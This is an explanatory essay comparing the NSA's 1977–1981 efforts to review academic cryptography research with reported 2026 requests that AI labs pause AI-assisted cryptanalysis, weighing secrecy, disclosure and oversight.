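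The NSA had stronger legal authority when an inventor applied for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office had to keep an application secret if the head of a defence agency thought disclosure would harm national security. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he explained the device to anyone but federal agents. The Patent Office gave him no reason, no end date and no information about how to appeal. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler.

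The government lifted both orders within the year, more because of protests and press coverage than because of any legal safeguard. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, said middle managers had mistakenly requested Davida's order for material that was already public. He said he had approved Nicolai's order himself after his reviewers disagreed, because he thought the agency should "err on the side of national security". The committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified.

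### Conditions on research grants

Most academics published papers without seeking patents, so the Act did not affect them. Inman admitted in a 1979 speech that the government's legal means of controlling private work on codes were "sparse", and that he knew of no limits on publishing such work inside the United States. He wanted powers like those the AEC had used against KMS, but Congress never granted them.

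Research grants gave the NSA another way to influence academics. The National Science Foundation had agreed to send the agency proposals on cryptography for comment. In 1980 Inman told the foundation that Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the MIT code, might seriously harm national security if they published their likely results. He suggested that the NSA might fund them instead.

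Adleman didn't want the NSA's money. He feared the agency would end his funding if he resisted an attempt to classify his work, and he called its dealings with the National Science Foundation "a very frightening collusion". The foundation funded him in December 1980 on the condition that he report any results that might need to be secret and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording and negotiated new terms for Rivest's grant. The university was already sending the NSA its cryptography papers whenever it sent them to other experts for comment.

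Inman could only advise the foundation, but the foundation could attach conditions to a grant (rung 4). His advice therefore carried more weight with Adleman than it would have if Adleman had paid for his own research.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They considered making every author submit cryptography papers to the NSA, but rejected the idea. None of them had sought a security clearance for the task, so they couldn't judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate if they had a choice.

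They recommended a trial on these terms:

- The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts at the same time as they sent them to a journal.
- It would return each manuscript promptly and explain, as far as it could, any change or delay it wanted.
- An author who disagreed could ask a committee of five to review the decision. The NSA's director would appoint two members and the president's science adviser would appoint three.
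- Authors and journals could decline to take part, or ignore the recommendations.

*Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981) made the terms public in a computing journal. They amounted to an advisory system with a modest duty to respond, except that the adviser was the one who had to give reasons.

Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the plan. In a minority report, he argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working codes. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau also saw the agreement as the end of mathematicians' freedom from government restraint. Physicists had lost that freedom at Los Alamos, and biologists had lost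 it under the rules on recombinant DNA.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It thought two affected national security, and it resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The whole field then consisted of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, so a large share of the researchers must have cooperated. But an author who expected trouble could withhold a paper, so the figures are weak evidence of how the scheme would have handled a truly alarming one. NSA officials also feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, and they disliked that journals reviewed papers at the same time as the agency did.

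The scheme never became compulsory, though Davida had feared it would, and it faded as the field grew in the 1980s. A 1989 case confirmed part of the NSA's worry. Xerox sent the agency a paper on two new ciphers by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, and the NSA asked it not to publish. A professor could have refused at little risk, but Xerox had large government contracts, and it agreed. However, one of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

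### What officials and labs have confirmed in 2026

Anthropic was still publishing its discoveries about codes in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's researchers used an AI model to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes. Governments and companies were already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist the powerful quantum computers that engineers hope to build, so researchers could test the replacements before everyone depended on them.

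Later discoveries were handled more secretly. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity bodies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum codes. Ollie Whitehouse, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

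In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said that the new post-quantum standards were unaffected, and that they had told the government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They restricted access to the findings and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

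### What rests on unnamed sources

The New York Times reported on 3 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA made the request some weeks earlier and also asked the companies to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies have confirmed the request.

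VandeHei gives a slightly different account in Axios. He reports that at least three labs, including Google to a lesser extent, told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The private talks had been going on since the summer. The labs had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration then asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every lab complied.

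The joint statement hints that the two companies did not fully agree with a pause. They announced no pause, defended testing their models' ability to break codes, and cited an article published the day before by Shafi Goldwasser, a prize-winning cryptographer, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They did, however, accept the secrecy that the NSA presumably wanted.

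If the reports are right, the request was for a pause, which would only stop work, and for a small team to coordinate with the NSA, which could let the agency influence who does the research and what they study. A lab that felt unable to refuse would then be taking direction from an agency that had given it no contract and had no legal power to command it.

Officials could try to make such an arrangement permanent by requiring researchers to hold security clearances or by giving the government a first look at findings. A first look would resemble the 1981 review and would burden a lab little if officials had to meet a deadline, like the 60 days in Adleman's grant. Clearances would change much more, because the government could remove researchers from their own field by withdrawing a clearance, as the AEC did with Oppenheimer. Most of the labs' foreign staff would also be ineligible from the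 start.

### Two requests compared

| | 1977–1981 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Secrecy orders for patents and disputed export rules, but nothing clear for ordinary papers | None announced, though officials had used export controls on AI models in June |
| Researchers | A few dozen, mostly academics | Staff at two or three labs, in unknown numbers |
| Cost of complying | Usually a short review | Less work on one subject, and tighter security |
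| Foreign rivals | Could read what Americans published | Could steal the findings or make the same ones |
| Publicity | Hearings, published terms and a printed dissent | Secret for months, then leaks and official statements |

The requests had a weak legal basis both times, but the labs have more to lose by refusing than the mathematicians did. The NSA could do little to a mathematician who ignored it in 1981, but by 2026 it helped decide which AI models the government reviewed and blocked. Nobody has reported that officials threatened a lab over cryptography, though the export controls of June may have made threats unnecessary.

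It is also easier to get a promise from a few chief executives than from dozens of professors, each of whom could publish alone. This advantage may not last, because anyone with a strong enough model may soon be able to do similar research. Freedom Bunker quotes a social media post claiming that, on the day the New York Times story appeared, the Chinese lab MiniMax published better attacks on a cipher designed by the NSA. The post calls this breaking the cipher, but the details given describe an attack on a weakened version. The post still suggests that Chinese researchers are working on similar problems in public.

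The labs could accept a pause in cryptography research at little commercial cost, because they don't make money by breaking codes. Pausing would therefore be weak evidence that they would postpone a profitable model when asked. The pause might also achieve less than it seems to, because a model's ability to break codes comes from its general skill at mathematics, which the labs would continue to improve even if nobody applied it to encryption.

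### The case for quiet cooperation

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can usually tell its maker, wait a few weeks for a repair and then publish. A flaw in the mathematics of encryption may take years to deal with, because banks, hospitals and governments have to replace the encryption in millions of machines. If a lab published its method of exploiting the flaw first, attackers could use it throughout that time. Even Goldwasser, who opposes slowing the research, favours careful disclosure and closer coordination between labs, security agencies and cryptographers (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her view is common in the field.

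The NSA is also an obvious body to consult because it employs many people who understand codes. Most agencies that might oversee AI don't have comparable expertise in AI. In 1982 Wallerstein wrote that review had worked in cryptography partly because of the NSA's technical competence and partly because there were few researchers and few troublesome papers, and that it might not work elsewhere for these reasons. Someone who wants to extend the 2026 arrangement to all frontier research would have to show that officials could judge a new training method as well as the NSA can judge a code.

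Private talks don't always delay a public warning. VandeHei reports that the labs' disclosures led the NSA to issue its December warning sooner than the labs expected.

### The NSA's interest in weak codes

The strongest reason to distrust the arrangement is that the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. In his 1979 speech, Inman worried that academics would duplicate some of the agency's successes, and that foreign governments would then improve their codes. An official with that worry has a reason to keep a weakness secret even when the public would benefit from fixing it.

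The NSA has sometimes acted on both interests at once. In the 1970s it convinced IBM that a shorter key would be enough for the Data Encryption Standard, a code for civilian use. The Senate committee found that the NSA had not tampered with the design, and cryptographers later discovered that the design resisted a kind of attack not publicly known in the 1970s. But a short key lets an attacker with enough computing power try every possible key, and in 1998 a private group did so in less than three days.

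Congress tried to separate the two interests in 1987 by putting NIST in charge of standards for civilian computer security, but the separation failed in at least one case. According to Freedom Bunker, documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA had got a flawed random-number generator into a NIST standard. Codes use random numbers to make keys, so someone who can predict the numbers may be able to read the messages. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. The next year, the House voted 383 to 43 to bar NIST from consulting the NSA or the CIA to alter such standards, but negotiators removed the ban from the final bill.

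In December 2026 the NSA seems to have acted more like a protector, because it urged people to replace their codes. An agency that only wanted to exploit the new weaknesses would not have done that. But the NSA could still use the weaknesses to read messages it had recorded earlier, and outsiders can't tell how it weighed protection against exploitation when it asked for a pause.

Secrecy also keeps independent experts from checking what officials tell the public. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST had issued only one short statement with no technical details, while the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, had provided the most useful information. As he understands it, outside experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy, and any who spoke out might lose access to the most important event in their field during their careers. These experts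 would normally tell the public whether "no immediate threat" was a fair summary.

With little information available in the meantime, rumours spread. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell by as much as 22% on 4 December, and OpenAI's research chief had to deny a story that the company had proved a result about the power of quantum computers. Some of this would have happened even with more openness, since traders also panic over published papers.

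Outsiders already have a way to check such findings on a small scale. In November, Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers a different set of results, on the mathematics behind some post-quantum codes. When it published them on 30 November, an independent panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, announced that the results did not threaten codes in use. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, considers the panel's work the most important part of the episode. A similar panel could examine secret findings and publish its judgement without revealing the method. It could also hear a lab's objections to a request from the NSA, much as the five-person committee of 1981 would have heard an author's. But it could not stop the Commerce Department from blocking the next model of a lab that refused such a request.
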